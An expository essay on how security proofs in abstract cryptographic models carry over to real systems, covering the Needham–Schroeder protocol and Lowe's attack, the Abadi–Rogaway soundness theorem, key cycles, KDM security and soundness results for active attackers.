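# When Proofs in an Abstract Model Hold in Reality: Cryptography's Experience and AI Safety Guarantees

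## What a security proof claims, and at which level

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a cryptographic system meets a stated goal against a stated kind of attacker. Cryptographers write such proofs for encryption schemes, digital signatures and protocols (fixed exchanges of messages between computers). The proof is about a model, which is a mathematical simplification of the system and its surroundings. The author of the proof decides what a message looks like in the model, what the attacker can do and what counts as a break. If the real system differs from the model in a way that matters, the system can be insecure even though the proof is correct. Cryptographers have spent more than twenty-five years working out when a proof about a model also holds for the real system. AI safety researchers now offer similar proofs about simplified descriptions of AI systems and the world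 they act in, and they face the same problem.

In all of this work, the *adversary* is the attacker as the model defines it, with a set of permitted actions or a limit on computing power but no assumed strategy. The *security goal* is a precise condition that the adversary must not be able to violate, such as a key staying secret or a computer never accepting a session with the wrong partner.

Cryptographers state and prove such goals at three levels of detail.

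| Level | What a message is | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic model | A formal term, such as "nonce N encrypted with key K" | Apply a fixed list of operations |
| Computational model | A string of bits | Run any efficient randomised algorithm |
| Implementation level | Data inside a running program | Also exploit the compiler, the hardware, timing and errors |

The symbolic model is the easiest to analyse and the furthest from reality. One protocol from 1978 has been analysed at all three levels, and its history shows what each level adds.

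### The Needham–Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, described a protocol by which two users of a network can each confirm the other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption. Every user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message for that user, and a secret key, without which nobody can decrypt it. It also relies on nonces, random numbers that a user generates for one run of the protocol and never uses again. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server, and most later analyses leave them out. The other three are these:

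1. A encrypts a fresh nonce Na and A's own name with B's public key, and sends the result to B.
2. B encrypts Na and a fresh nonce Nb with A's public key, and sends the result to A.
3. A encrypts Nb with B's public key, and sends the result to B.

Only B can decrypt message 1, so when A gets Na back, it should be sure it is talking to B. Likewise, only A can decrypt message 2, so B should be sure it is talking to A when it gets Nb back.

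Needham and Schroeder stated assumptions that line up well with the three levels. They assumed an intruder who sits on every communication path and can alter, copy, replay or invent messages. They also assumed that nobody can find a key by exhaustive search or cryptanalysis, which concerns the computational model, and that each user has a secure computer, which concerns the implementation level. They ended by warning that protocols of this sort are prone to "extremely subtle errors" and calling for techniques to verify them.

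No one published a break for seventeen years, and in the meantime an incorrect proof of the protocol appeared in print. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that an intruder can impersonate A to B without breaking any encryption. In Lowe's analysis, the intruder is also an ordinary user of the network, whom other people may contact in good faith. The error is inferring "A is talking to me" from "only A can decrypt message 2". Message 2 does not name its sender, so if A has opened a session with the intruder, A can mistake B's reply for the intruder's. A's answer then convinces B to accept a session with A, although A never tried to reach B. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder can then send it a payment instruction in A's name.

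Needham and Schroeder had guarded against a related danger in the same paper. In their version for conventional encryption, where both sides share a key, they explained that the server's reply must name the intended partner, since an intruder could otherwise substitute someone else. Lowe's repair applies the same precaution to message 2 by having B include B's own name in the encrypted part. During the attack, A expects the intruder's name and therefore rejects the message. Cryptographers call the repaired version the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol.

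### What the symbolic proof establishes

Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, and limited the conjecture to attacks that do not depend on properties of the encryption method. A year later Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, gave a proof in the symbolic model, also known as the Dolev–Yao model after the two computer scientists who introduced it. Here a message is a name, a nonce or a key, or something built from these by joining and encrypting. The intruder can overhear and intercept everything on the network, and can send any message that follows from five rules:

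- The intruder can produce any message already seen.
- From two messages, the intruder can produce the two joined together.
- From a joined message, the intruder can produce either part.
- From a message and a key, the intruder can produce the encryption of the message with that key.
- From an encrypted message and the matching decryption key, the intruder can produce the contents.

In a Dolev-Yao model, the attacker can do only what the model's rules allow. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) explain in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* that a term the attacker cannot derive by these rules is therefore completely secret, and that two terms are different unless the rules make them equal. Real ciphertexts are not guaranteed to have either property.

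Lowe wrote the security goal as a condition on the order of events. B may commit to a session with A only if A has started a run with B, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. He checked this condition with FDR, a program that searches a finite system for sequences of events that violate a condition. FDR confirmed that in the original protocol A never commits to a session unless B has taken part. The other half of the goal failed, and the sequence of events that FDR returned was the attack. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. To rule out attacks on larger systems, Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

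The result therefore holds for any number of users and sessions, against any intruder who follows the rules. It does not cover an intruder who does something to a ciphertext that the rules do not list.

Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, gives the usual justification for treating encryption as perfect, which is that no protocol could be secure without good encryption and the attacks of interest are those that bypass it. A practical reason is that a proof in the symbolic model can be short enough to leave to a machine. Backes and colleagues observe that handmade proofs about protocols go wrong because so many interleavings of messages need checking, and that people take shortcuts and do not want to proofread such details in the work of others. ProVerif, a widely used tool, represents the protocol and the adversary as logical clauses and searches them for a derivation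 of an attack, although the tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) notes that the search may never finish.

Attacks carry over from the symbolic model to real implementations more easily than proofs do. Lowe's attack works against every cryptographic implementation of the original protocol, because a real intruder can carry out each of its steps. Symbolic proofs, however, rest on assumptions that Backes and colleagues say originally had no foundation in real cryptography. They knew of no protocol with a symbolic proof that had been broken when built on standard, provably secure cryptosystems, but artificial counterexamples were possible. Much depends on the meaning of "provably secure", which the computational model defines.

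### From terms to bit strings

In the computational model, the adversary is any randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys). The adversary plays a game against the system, and the proof bounds its probability of winning. That probability cannot be zero, since the adversary can always guess the key. Security definitions usually require the adversary's advantage, or chance of success beyond what blind guessing would give, to be *negligible*. This means that the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as keys get longer. For keys of n bits, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ and any fixed positive probability, however small, are not.

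Most computational proofs are *reductions*. The cryptographer shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving a problem that experts believe to be hard, such as a problem in number theory. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, gives the ideal form of the bound:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(solver succeeds) + ε

Here ε is very small and the solver takes only slightly longer than the attack, so cryptographers call the reduction tight. Many reductions lose a multiplicative factor, which can matter in practice. If the factor is 2³⁰ and the solver's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, the proof limits the attack's chance of success only to about 2⁻⁵⁰. Whether or not the reduction is tight, the guarantee depends on the problem being hard, and a fast method for solving it would leave the proof correct but useless.

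Encryption has two standard security goals in this model. For *security against chosen plaintexts*, the adversary repeatedly submits two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them, always the first or always the second. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess which with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. For *security against chosen ciphertexts*, the adversary may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except those it received as encryptions of its submitted messages.

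The second definition lets the attacker obtain decryptions, which is realistic for a protocol. Honest users decrypt whatever arrives and then respond to it, so an attacker can use them to decrypt some ciphertexts. A scheme that meets only the first definition may also let an outsider turn a ciphertext into an encryption of a related message without learning the contents of either, and no rule in Lowe's list corresponds to this.

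*A Computational Analysis of the Needham-Schroeder Protocol* (2003) presents an attack on the repaired protocol when the encryption scheme is ElGamal, a well-known public-key scheme, and concludes that security against chosen-plaintext attacks is not enough. It also proves that the protocol achieves mutual authentication if the scheme is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Lowe's theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the five rules cover everything anyone can do with a ciphertext, and that assumption fails with ElGamal.

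Strong encryption is also not quite sufficient. Bana, Adão and Sakurada (2012), in *Computationally Complete Symbolic Attacker in Action*, found that the proof also needs the assumption that a program cannot read a random nonce as a shorter nonce followed by a name. This confusion cannot arise in the symbolic model, where a nonce and a pair are different kinds of term. In a program that simply concatenates data and uses eight-bit names, it happens with probability 1 in 256. Longer keys do not reduce that probability, so it is not negligible, and a nonce can lose its secrecy as a result. Checking the length of each nonce removes the problem. Earlier proofs of the protocol did not reveal the problem because they assumed, sometimes without saying so, that each bit string could be read in only one way.

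### From bit strings to running code

A programmer can forget to write a length check. Proofs at the implementation level are about the program itself. In *Computational Verification of C Protocol Implementations by Symbolic Execution*, Aizatulin, Gordon and Jürjens (2012) start from the C source code of a protocol. They run the code on symbols instead of actual inputs, record what it computes and sends, and translate the record into a description for CryptoVerif, a tool that produces proofs in the computational model. If CryptoVerif succeeds, the original C program is secure in the computational sense. The repository for their tool, tari3x's *csec-modex*, includes an implementation of the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol among the programs they analysed.

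This result also has conditions. The slides for the work, *Computational Verification of C Protocols* (2012), list the main ones. The method assumes the encryption routines are correct, and it covers only one path through the program, so it would miss an error on another branch.

A program's physical behaviour can reveal secrets even when every message is correct. For example, its running time can depend on a secret key, so an attacker who measures the time may learn something about the key. Researchers therefore add a *leakage model*, a statement of what they assume the program's execution reveals. In a common version, as Barthe explains, the attacker sees which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it uses, and the goal is that neither depends on a secret. Source code that meets this goal can compile to a program that doesn't, because mainstream compilers sometimes introduce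 new branches.

### The general form of a soundness theorem

The condition on ciphertexts and the condition on nonces came to light for one protocol at a time. A *soundness theorem* does the work for a whole class of systems at once. Its general form is:

*If* the system meets the security goal in the abstract model against every attacker the model allows, *and* the concrete system satisfies a list of stated conditions, *then* no efficient attacker violates the goal in the concrete system with probability greater than ε.

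The bound ε may be an explicit number or negligible. When security proofs in the symbolic model also hold in the computational model, researchers call this computational soundness. *A Survey of Symbolic Methods in Computational Analysis of Cryptographic Systems* (Cortier, Kremer and Warinschi, 2010) describes work on it as a search for sufficient conditions. Abadi and Rogaway proved the first computational soundness theorem, for attackers who only listen.

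The lecture slides *Cryptographically sound formal verification of security protocols* show one way to prove security against an attacker who also interferes. One translates a run of the protocol with real bit strings into symbolic terms. If the translated run obeys the symbolic rules, the symbolic proof already covers it. If it does not, the attacker must have forged a signature or guessed a value that had appeared only in encrypted form, and a reduction turns that into a break of the signature or encryption scheme. If the schemes are secure, such a run occurs only with negligible probability.

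A soundness theorem applies only to proofs done in the abstract model it covers. Backes and colleagues obtained such a theorem for a modified Dolev–Yao model. Because of the modifications, none of the existing symbolic proofs of the repaired protocol carried over directly, and they had to prove the protocol secure again in the modified model.

"Soundness" has other meanings in neighbouring fields. A *sound verifier* is a checking tool that never certifies a false claim. This property relates the tool to a model, whereas a soundness theorem relates one model to another. A sound verifier could therefore certify the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol in the symbolic model even though the ElGamal version is open to attack. Logicians and programming-language researchers similarly call a set of rules sound if only true statements follow from it. In zero-knowledge proofs, where one party convinces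 another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, soundness means that a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement.

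## A theorem for eavesdroppers

In *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (2000), Abadi and Rogaway presented their theorem about eavesdroppers, which covers shared-key encryption. It gives conditions under which two messages that look alike in the symbolic model also look alike as bit strings. These conditions include assumptions about the encryption that users of symbolic methods had seldom spelled out. The conference paper omitted the proof, but they published it in full in the 2002 journal version.

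### Expressions and patterns

Messages in the symbolic half of the theorem are *expressions*, and there are four kinds:

- a bit, 0 or 1
- a key symbol, such as J, K or L
- a pair (M, N) of two expressions
- an encryption {M}K of an expression M under a key K

Strings of bits can represent names and numbers, so these four kinds are enough to express a lot. Longer lists such as (K, 0, 1) stand for pairs inside pairs.

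The eavesdropper sees one expression and starts with no keys. The rules for what it can derive are essentially Lowe's five, adapted to shared keys. It recovers keys in rounds, reading every key that appears unencrypted, decrypting whatever those keys open, and repeating until a round yields no new keys. From (K, {L}K, {0}L, {1}J), it gets K in the first round and L in the second. It cannot decrypt {1}J because J never appears as a message.

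The *pattern* of an expression is what remains when a blank, □, replaces every ciphertext the eavesdropper cannot open. The pattern of the example is (K, {L}K, {0}L, □). Two expressions are *equivalent* if they have the same pattern, possibly after a consistent renaming of keys.

| First expression | Second expression | Patterns | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({0}K, {1}K) | ({0}K, {0}K) | Both (□, □) | Yes |
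| (K, {0}K, {1}K) | (K, {0}K, {0}K) | The expressions themselves | No |
| ({0}K, {1}K) | ({0}K, {1}L) | Both (□, □) | Yes |
| (K, {({0}L, 0)}K) | (K, {({1}L, 0)}K) | Both (K, {(□, 0)}K) | Yes |
| {0}K | {((1, 1), (1, 1))}K | Both □ | Yes |

In the first row, an eavesdropper without K cannot tell encryptions of two different bits from two encryptions of the same bit. In the second row the sender also transmits K, so the eavesdropper can decrypt everything and see the difference.

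The other "yes" rows depend on assumptions about encryption that are easy to miss. The third row is right only if ciphertexts do not reveal whether they share a key, and the last row only if a ciphertext hides the length of its contents. Even the first row requires that encrypting the same bit twice produces ciphertexts that look unrelated, which rules out any scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way.

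### The theorem and its conditions

To turn an expression into bit strings, one runs the scheme's key generator once for each key symbol, then works outwards from the innermost parts, joining pairs and encrypting with the real algorithm. Each string carries a tag marking it as a key, a bit, a pair or a ciphertext. The tags prevent the kind of ambiguity that Bana, Adão and Sakurada found with nonces, where one string can be read in two ways. Because key generation and encryption are random, an expression corresponds to a probability distribution over strings for each key length.

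Two such distributions are *indistinguishable* if no efficient adversary can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other with more than a negligible advantage. The theorem then reads:

If M and N are equivalent expressions without key cycles, and the encryption scheme is type-0 secure, then the distributions for M and N are indistinguishable.

A key cycle occurs when a key encrypts itself, directly or through other keys. Abadi and Rogaway's *type-0 security* requires encryption to hide message length and whether two ciphertexts share a message or a key. They define it by a game in which an adversary can send messages to two encryption boxes. In the genuine version, each box encrypts what it receives under its own independent key. In the fake version, both boxes ignore their input and encrypt one fixed string under a shared key. The scheme is type-0 secure if no efficient adversary can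 tell the two versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

This is stronger than security against chosen plaintexts, the usual definition, which allows a ciphertext to reveal both the length of the message and which key produced it. Abadi and Rogaway believed that no one had previously studied hiding which key was used, although other researchers were studying it at the same time. CBC and counter mode, two standard ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher (a keyed scrambling of fixed-size blocks), do hide it. If the cipher is good and the starting value is random, their output looks like random bits and so does not identify the key. According to the journal version, standard public-key methods based on RSA lack this property.

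### The hybrid argument

The proof is a reduction that turns any adversary able to distinguish two equivalent expressions into an attack on the encryption scheme. Comparing the two expressions directly is awkward because they may have different numbers of keys in different places. Abadi and Rogaway therefore used a *hybrid argument*, which connects the expressions by a chain of intermediate patterns and changes how one key is treated at each step.

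Take M = ({K}L, {1}K) and N = ({1}J, {1}J). The eavesdropper recovers no keys from either, and both have the pattern (□, □). The chain is:

1. ({K}L, {1}K), which is M
2. (□, {1}K), after blanking everything under L
3. (□, □), after blanking everything under K
4. ({1}J, {1}J), which is N, after filling in everything under J

Patterns with blanks must also correspond to bit strings, so the proof fills every blank with an encryption of a fixed string under a key used only for this purpose.

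Suppose an adversary distinguishes M from N with advantage ε. The chain has three steps, so the adversary must distinguish the two ends of at least one step with advantage ε/3 or more. If it is the first step, we can build an attacker on the encryption scheme. The attacker generates K, encrypts the bit 1 under K, and asks the left-hand box to encrypt K. Genuine boxes produce a sample of line 1, with the box's secret key in the role of L, and fake boxes produce a sample of line 2. The attacker passes the sample to the adversary and copies its answer, which distinguishes genuine boxes from fake ones with advantage at least ε/3. For a type-0 secure scheme that advantage must be negligible, so ε must be negligible too. The other steps work the same way, with the right-hand box supplying any blanks that are already in place.

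The proof must blank the ciphertexts under L before those under K because L encrypts K. If it began with K, K would be the secret key inside the box, and the attacker would have to produce {K}L without knowing K. The proof can therefore blank the ciphertexts under a hidden key only after it has blanked every ciphertext that contains that key. Some order satisfies this rule whenever there are no key cycles. In ({K}L, {L}K), each ciphertext would have to be blanked before the other, so the proof cannot start.

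In general, if M has m hidden keys and N has n, the chain has m + n steps. The adversary's advantage against the expressions is at most m + n times the best advantage that an attacker with slightly more running time has against the scheme. Abadi and Rogaway's worked example has four hidden keys on one side and three on the other, so an adversary with advantage 0.50 could be turned into an attacker on the scheme with advantage at least 0.50/7, or about 0.07. The number of keys stays fixed as the keys get longer, and a negligible quantity multiplied by a fixed number is still negligible.

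### Why key cycles break the result

A simple counterexample shows that the theorem itself, and not just one method of proving it, fails for the shortest cycle. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton gave a version of it in *Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages* (2002). The counterexample slightly alters any scheme that is secure against chosen plaintexts. The new scheme normally outputs a 0 followed by the old ciphertext, but if the message is the key itself, it outputs a 1 followed by the unencrypted key.

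The altered scheme still meets the standard definition. In the game that defines security, the adversary chooses the messages without knowing the key, so it can trigger the special case only by guessing the key. But anyone who sees a single encryption of the key under itself learns the key. {K}K and {0}K are equivalent in the symbolic model because both have the pattern □, but as bit strings they differ in the first bit.

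In 2000, Abadi and Rogaway's proof did not work for longer cycles, but they had no counterexample. Cryptographers have since found schemes that meet the standard definition of security but fail on longer cycles. According to Wu's *Two Views of Cryptography and the Gap In-Between* (2025), these constructions depend on specific assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems, whereas the one-key example needs only a secure scheme to start from. Wu also proved that a secure scheme that fails on cycles of one length can be turned into one that fails on cycles of any shorter length.

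Cycles are uncommon in well-designed protocols, but they occur. Black and colleagues mention backup systems that encrypt a complete system image, possibly including their own key. Wu cites BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, where a key may encrypt the disk it is stored on.

Cryptographers disagreed about whether to avoid cycles or strengthen the computational definitions to cover them. Abadi and Rogaway thought that designers should generally avoid cycles because little was known about them, and remarked that symbolic methods usually permitted them without discussion. Black and colleagues saw nothing intuitively wrong with encrypting one's own key. They thought the symbolic model captured a sound intuition about what encryption should do, and that computational cryptographers should find definitions and schemes to match it. The counterexample gives both positions some support. It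 proves that the standard definition is too weak for cycles, but it relies on a scheme that nobody would design except to prove this.

### Key-dependent-message security

Black and colleagues proposed a stronger definition, *key-dependent-message (KDM) security*. The game begins with a list of secret keys. The adversary may choose any key on the list and submit a function, which the game applies to the entire list. The adversary then receives an encryption, under the chosen key, of either the function's output or a string of zeros of the same length, and must work out which kind of answer it is getting. Because the function can return one of the keys or combine several, the adversary can obtain encryptions of messages that depend on keys it has never seen.

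The definition must limit the adversary to functions whose output length does not depend on the keys. Otherwise the adversary could submit a function that returns one bit if the first bit of a key is 1 and two bits if it is 0. Encryption usually reveals length, so the adversary could read the key one bit at a time.

Black and colleagues also gave a simple scheme that meets the definition. To encrypt a message M under a key K, the sender picks a random string R, computes H(K, R), and sends R together with the bitwise sum (exclusive or) of H(K, R) and M. Here H is a *random oracle*, an imaginary public function with independent random outputs that stands in for a hash function. For keys of k bits and an adversary that makes at most q queries, they proved

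advantage ≤ q² / 2^(k−2).

With 128-bit keys and 2⁴⁰ queries, that is 2⁻⁴⁶. They knew of no scheme that provably met the definition without a random oracle and left the question open. Later work, which Wu cites, produced a scheme that withstands cycles under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in number theory. Security against cycles is weaker than full KDM security, which covers arbitrary functions of the keys.

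KDM security removes the obstacle in the hybrid argument. An attacker that needs {K}L for its sample no longer has to know K, because it can submit the function that returns K. Adão, Bana and colleagues first proved a theorem of this kind for public-key encryption in *Soundness of Formal Encryption in the Presence of Key-Cycles*. By 2009, as Wu recounts, the same researchers had shown that Abadi and Rogaway's logic is sound for all expressions, even those with cycles, if the encryption is KDM secure.

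Micciancio (2009) instead changed the symbolic attacker. In the original procedure, the eavesdropper starts with no keys and adds those that can be recovered. Micciancio's eavesdropper starts with all the keys, discards any that could not be recovered from the expression using the keys still held, and repeats this until no more can be discarded. For {0}K, the key K is discarded because it never appears as a message. For {K}K, it is kept because someone who held K could decrypt the ciphertext and find K inside. The two expressions are therefore no longer equivalent, so the theorem does not apply to them and they are no longer a counterexample. When an expression has no cycles, both procedures end with the same keys. With this change the theorem holds for every expression, and Wu notes that security against chosen plaintexts is enough. However, the symbolic analysis is more pessimistic, since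 it treats keys in a cycle as known even when the actual scheme would protect them.

### The length condition

The original theorem requires encryption to hide the length of a message, but most encryption roughly reveals it. Abadi and Rogaway showed that a scheme that hides repetitions and keys becomes type-0 secure if all messages are padded to a fixed maximum length before encryption. Padding wastes space, however, and works only if there is a largest message. They allowed the encryption algorithm to replace anything outside the permitted set of messages with a fixed string, so an over-long message stays secret but never reaches the recipient. The theorem still holds for such a scheme because it concerns only secrecy.

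The other remedy is to put more information into the pattern. The pattern can use a separate blank for each message size instead of one blank for all, so that two ciphertexts match only if their contents have the same size. Abadi and Rogaway mentioned this option but avoided it because it made the definitions more complicated. In the version of the logic that Wu uses, the pattern of a closed ciphertext keeps the name of the key and the shape of the contents, meaning the arrangement of pairs, encryptions, keys and data without their values. ({0}K, {1}K) and ({0}K, {1}L) are then no longer equivalent, so the encryption need not hide which key it used. Changing the patterns is often more practical than padding, because it fits the theorem to encryption people already use.

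### The converse

Soundness means that equivalent expressions produce indistinguishable bit strings. *Completeness* is the converse: if two expressions are not equivalent, some efficient adversary can tell their bit strings apart. If completeness holds, users of the symbolic model know that any difference they find in it is real.

The converse of the original theorem fails, for a trivial reason that Abadi and Rogaway gave. If the scheme's permitted messages do not include the strings for the bits 0 and 1, the scheme encrypts the same fixed string in place of both. The expressions (K, {0}K) and (K, {1}K) then have identical distributions, although they are not equivalent.

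Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Completeness Theorems for the Abadi-Rogaway Logic of Encrypted Expressions*, found a more natural failure of completeness, in which the encryption function is secure but two expressions are indistinguishable without being equivalent. The expressions (K, {1}K) and (K, {1}L) illustrate the difficulty. In the symbolic model, the eavesdropper can open the ciphertext in the first expression but not in the second. In the computational model, the eavesdropper can try K on both ciphertexts, but must be able to recognise that K is the wrong key for the second. Definitions of secrecy do not require a wrong key to produce a recognisable error. Micciancio and Warinschi obtained completeness by using authenticated encryption, which also prevents outsiders from making valid ciphertexts.

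Horvitz and Gligor's *Weak Key Authenticity and the Computational Completeness of Formal Encryption* gives the exact condition for computational completeness. An efficient test must distinguish a ciphertext paired with its own key from a ciphertext paired with a random key, with non-negligible advantage on the messages that the expressions produce. This condition is weaker than authenticated encryption and weaker than requiring that decryption with a wrong key almost always fail. Horvitz and Gligor constructed a scheme that meets their condition but not the requirement about wrong keys.

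Wu proved completeness for KDM-secure schemes as a class, meaning that if two expressions are not equivalent in Abadi and Rogaway's logic, at least one KDM-secure scheme makes them distinguishable, even if they contain cycles. Together with the soundness result for cycles, this shows that two expressions are equivalent in the logic exactly when every KDM-secure scheme makes them indistinguishable. A particular scheme may also make other pairs indistinguishable. For Micciancio's logic and security against chosen-plaintext attacks, Wu extended completeness to some expressions in which a key encrypts itself, but the general case remains open.

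### A machine-checked proof

A mistake in a soundness theorem would affect every analysis that relied on it. Corin's *Computational Soundness of Formal Encryption in Coq* therefore formalises the Abadi–Rogaway theorem in Coq, a program that checks each step of a human-written proof. Corin describes this as the first mechanised computational soundness result. The formalisation has 98 definitions and 65 lemmas besides the main theorem, in 2,853 lines of code.

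Much of the work went into details that cryptographers take for granted in paper proofs. For example, they normally assert without proof that an attacker built from an efficient adversary is itself efficient. Corin restricted such attackers to a few building blocks, with no unbounded loops, and counted their steps. The formalisation also showed where the proof depends on the numbering of the keys, and that departing from the original proof by supplying an incomplete set of keys can produce wrong patterns.

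Corin's final theorem does not mention key cycles, but the proof excludes cycles of hidden keys by assuming a function that renumbers the keys so that each hidden key encrypts only keys with lower numbers. Hidden keys that form a cycle cannot be numbered this way. Coq can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a reader who looked only at the final statement would miss this assumption.

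### From single messages to protocols

With the theorem, nobody has to write a new reduction for each message. Comparing two patterns is enough, and a program can do that quickly, since Horvitz and Gligor showed that the search for readable parts takes at most as many rounds as the expression has symbols. The result still depends on the encryption, and for counter mode with padding, this means the block cipher must be indistinguishable from a random permutation. Cryptographers assume that it is because attacks have failed. The theorem also leaves out public keys, signatures and hash functions. Abadi and Rogaway named the last two, along with complete protocols, as the next things to study.

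In a complete protocol, the attacker can influence what honest users encrypt, a difficulty that better encryption alone does not remove. The theorem covers an expression that is fixed before the eavesdropper sees it, so anyone can inspect it for cycles. Black and colleagues describe an attacker who records a message containing an encrypted session key and later replays it as if it were a nonce, so that an honest user encrypts it under that same session key. They considered this cycle harmless, but it does not appear in the protocol's description and arises only because the attacker can send messages as well as read them.

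## Theorems for active attackers, their conditions and their limits

An active attacker influences what honest users send, so *Soundness of Formal Encryption in the Presence of Active Adversaries* (Micciancio and Warinschi, 2004) compares whole runs of a protocol instead of fixed messages. Its central result, which later researchers call the *mapping lemma*, is that a real attacker can almost never produce a run that a symbolic attacker could not.

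### The mapping lemma

The lemma covers protocols in which an initiator and a responder take turns sending messages, such as the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol. Messages consist of names, nonces and public keys, which the sender may join and encrypt with the other side's public key. Many sessions can run at once. All messages pass through the attacker, who can start a session between any two users, deliver any message to either side and read the reply. The attacker can also take over some users and learn their secret keys. A user who receives a message of the wrong form abandons the session.

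Micciancio and Warinschi describe this system twice, once symbolically, with an attacker bound by the Dolev–Yao rules, and once concretely, in the computational model. A *trace* records, after each delivery, how far every user has got in every session and which names and nonces the user holds. A concrete trace *implements* a symbolic one if replacing each symbol with its own distinct bit string turns the symbolic trace into the concrete trace. The lemma then reads:

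If the encryption scheme is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks, then for every efficient attacker, the concrete trace implements the trace of some permitted symbolic attacker, except with negligible probability.

The proof first fixes every random choice that the users and the attacker make. This determines all the keys and nonces in the run, so one can label each with a symbol. Any string that serves as a nonce but did not come from an honest user must come from the attacker, and it gets a new symbol. With these labels, one can always translate the concrete attack into a list of symbolic messages, but the list may include a message that the rules do not let a symbolic attacker derive.

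Suppose the attacker sends a message that no symbolic attacker could produce. That message must contain an honest user's nonce that the attacker could not have derived. If the nonce is unencrypted, the attacker has read it out of a ciphertext without the key. Otherwise the attacker has produced a new ciphertext containing a value it does not know. In the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol, for instance, B sends the nonce Nb only under A's public key. An attacker without A's secret key might send B an encryption of Nb under B's key before A has done so, which no symbolic attacker could do.

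A reduction uses such an attacker to break the encryption scheme. It plays the chosen-ciphertext game and runs the honest users itself. It prepares two values for the nonce, n₀ and n₁. Whenever a user has to send a ciphertext containing the nonce, the reduction submits both versions of the message to the game, which returns an encryption of one without revealing which, and the reduction passes this on. When the forbidden message arrives, the reduction submits it for decryption, which the rules allow because the ciphertext did not come from the game. The decrypted message contains n₀ or n₁, and this reveals which version the game has been encrypting. If the scheme were secure only against chosen plaintexts, the reduction could not decrypt the message. The attack on the ElGamal version of the protocol exploits the same gap.

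The reduction does not know in advance which nonce the attacker will expose, in which message, or where in that message. It has to guess all three. Let Ns be the number of sessions, Nr the number of messages in a session, Nn the most nonces a user creates in a session, and No the most nonces in a message. Multiplying out the guesses gives

P(no permitted symbolic attacker matches the run) ≤ 2 · Ns² · Nr · Nn · No · (advantage against the encryption scheme).

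Micciancio and Warinschi give a smaller factor, proportional to Ns, in an analysis they call informal, but the nonce and the message can each come from any session. Allowing for both choices, the factor is about 2⁴⁴ for the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol with a million sessions. If no attacker has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against the encryption of all the users together, the bound is about 2⁻³⁶.

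To apply the lemma, one states the security goal as two sets of acceptable traces, one symbolic and one concrete. If every concrete trace that implements an acceptable symbolic trace is also acceptable, a symbolic proof of the goal implies a computational one. Mutual authentication meets this condition because it depends only on who has finished which sessions with whom. Micciancio and Warinschi left secrecy, signatures and most uses of symmetric keys for later work. *Completing the Picture* (Janvier, Lakhnech and Mazaré, 2005) added signatures and the exchange of keys.

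### Simulation and universal composability

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner had published a broader result in 2003. They used *simulation*, in which a cryptographer describes an ideal system that is secure by construction and proves that a real system can take its place. This means showing that for every attacker on the real system there is an attacker on the ideal one such that honest users cannot tell which system they are using. The cryptographer usually does this by building a *simulator*, a program that runs the real attacker and translates between it and the ideal system.

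A composition theorem then lets designers prove a larger system secure using the ideal component and swap in the real one. Canetti's version of this approach, *universal composability*, gives a stronger guarantee than the mapping lemma because the replacement is safe in any surrounding protocol and preserves secrecy as well as trace properties.

In the ideal system of Backes and colleagues, a trusted machine runs a cryptographic library. A user who asks it to encrypt a message gets back a handle, which is a local name for a new entry in the machine's database. The entry records the key and the message but contains no ciphertext. To decrypt the entry, another user must present handles for both it and the secret key. The real library offers the same commands but runs actual cryptographic algorithms and returns handles to bit strings, so a protocol written for one library also runs on the other.

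To make the proof work, they weakened the ideal library and strengthened the real one. In the ideal library, the attacker may learn the length of an encrypted message, and may turn an honest user's signature into a different valid signature on the same message. The real library tags every object with its type, adds random strings to signatures and ciphertexts, and attaches to each signature the public key that verifies it. Without the attached key, an attacker might be able to create a key pair under which somebody else's signature is also valid. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme does not rule this out. A recipient could then credit the attacker with a message the attacker had never seen.

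Backes and colleagues wrote the soundness proof by hand, and its full version has 68 pages. They found errors while writing it. They asked readers to double-check the result and warned against accepting similar claims from anyone who defines a simulator but does not prove that it works. Barthe reports that Sprenger and colleagues later formalised the symbolic model in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to verify protocols including Needham–Schroeder–Lowe.

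Canetti and Herzog applied universal composability to whole protocols instead of a library. They related symbolic descriptions of mutual authentication and key exchange to ideal versions of those tasks, and used ProVerif to automate the symbolic part (Blanchet 2023, *CryptoVerif*). Their method is narrower than the library. Public-key encryption is the only cryptographic operation it allows, and according to Backes and colleagues, it excludes loops and needs a separate secrecy argument for each task.

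### Equivalence and dishonest keys

Some goals compare two systems and cannot be stated as a condition on individual traces. In electronic voting, for example, an attacker should not be able to tell an election in which Alice votes *a* and Bob votes *b* from one in which they swap votes. In the symbolic model, two processes are *observationally equivalent* if no other process that interacts with them can tell them apart. *Computational soundness of observational equivalence* (Comon-Lundh and Cortier, 2009) showed that observational equivalence implies computational indistinguishability for a class of processes that use symmetric encryption and send all their messages through the attacker.

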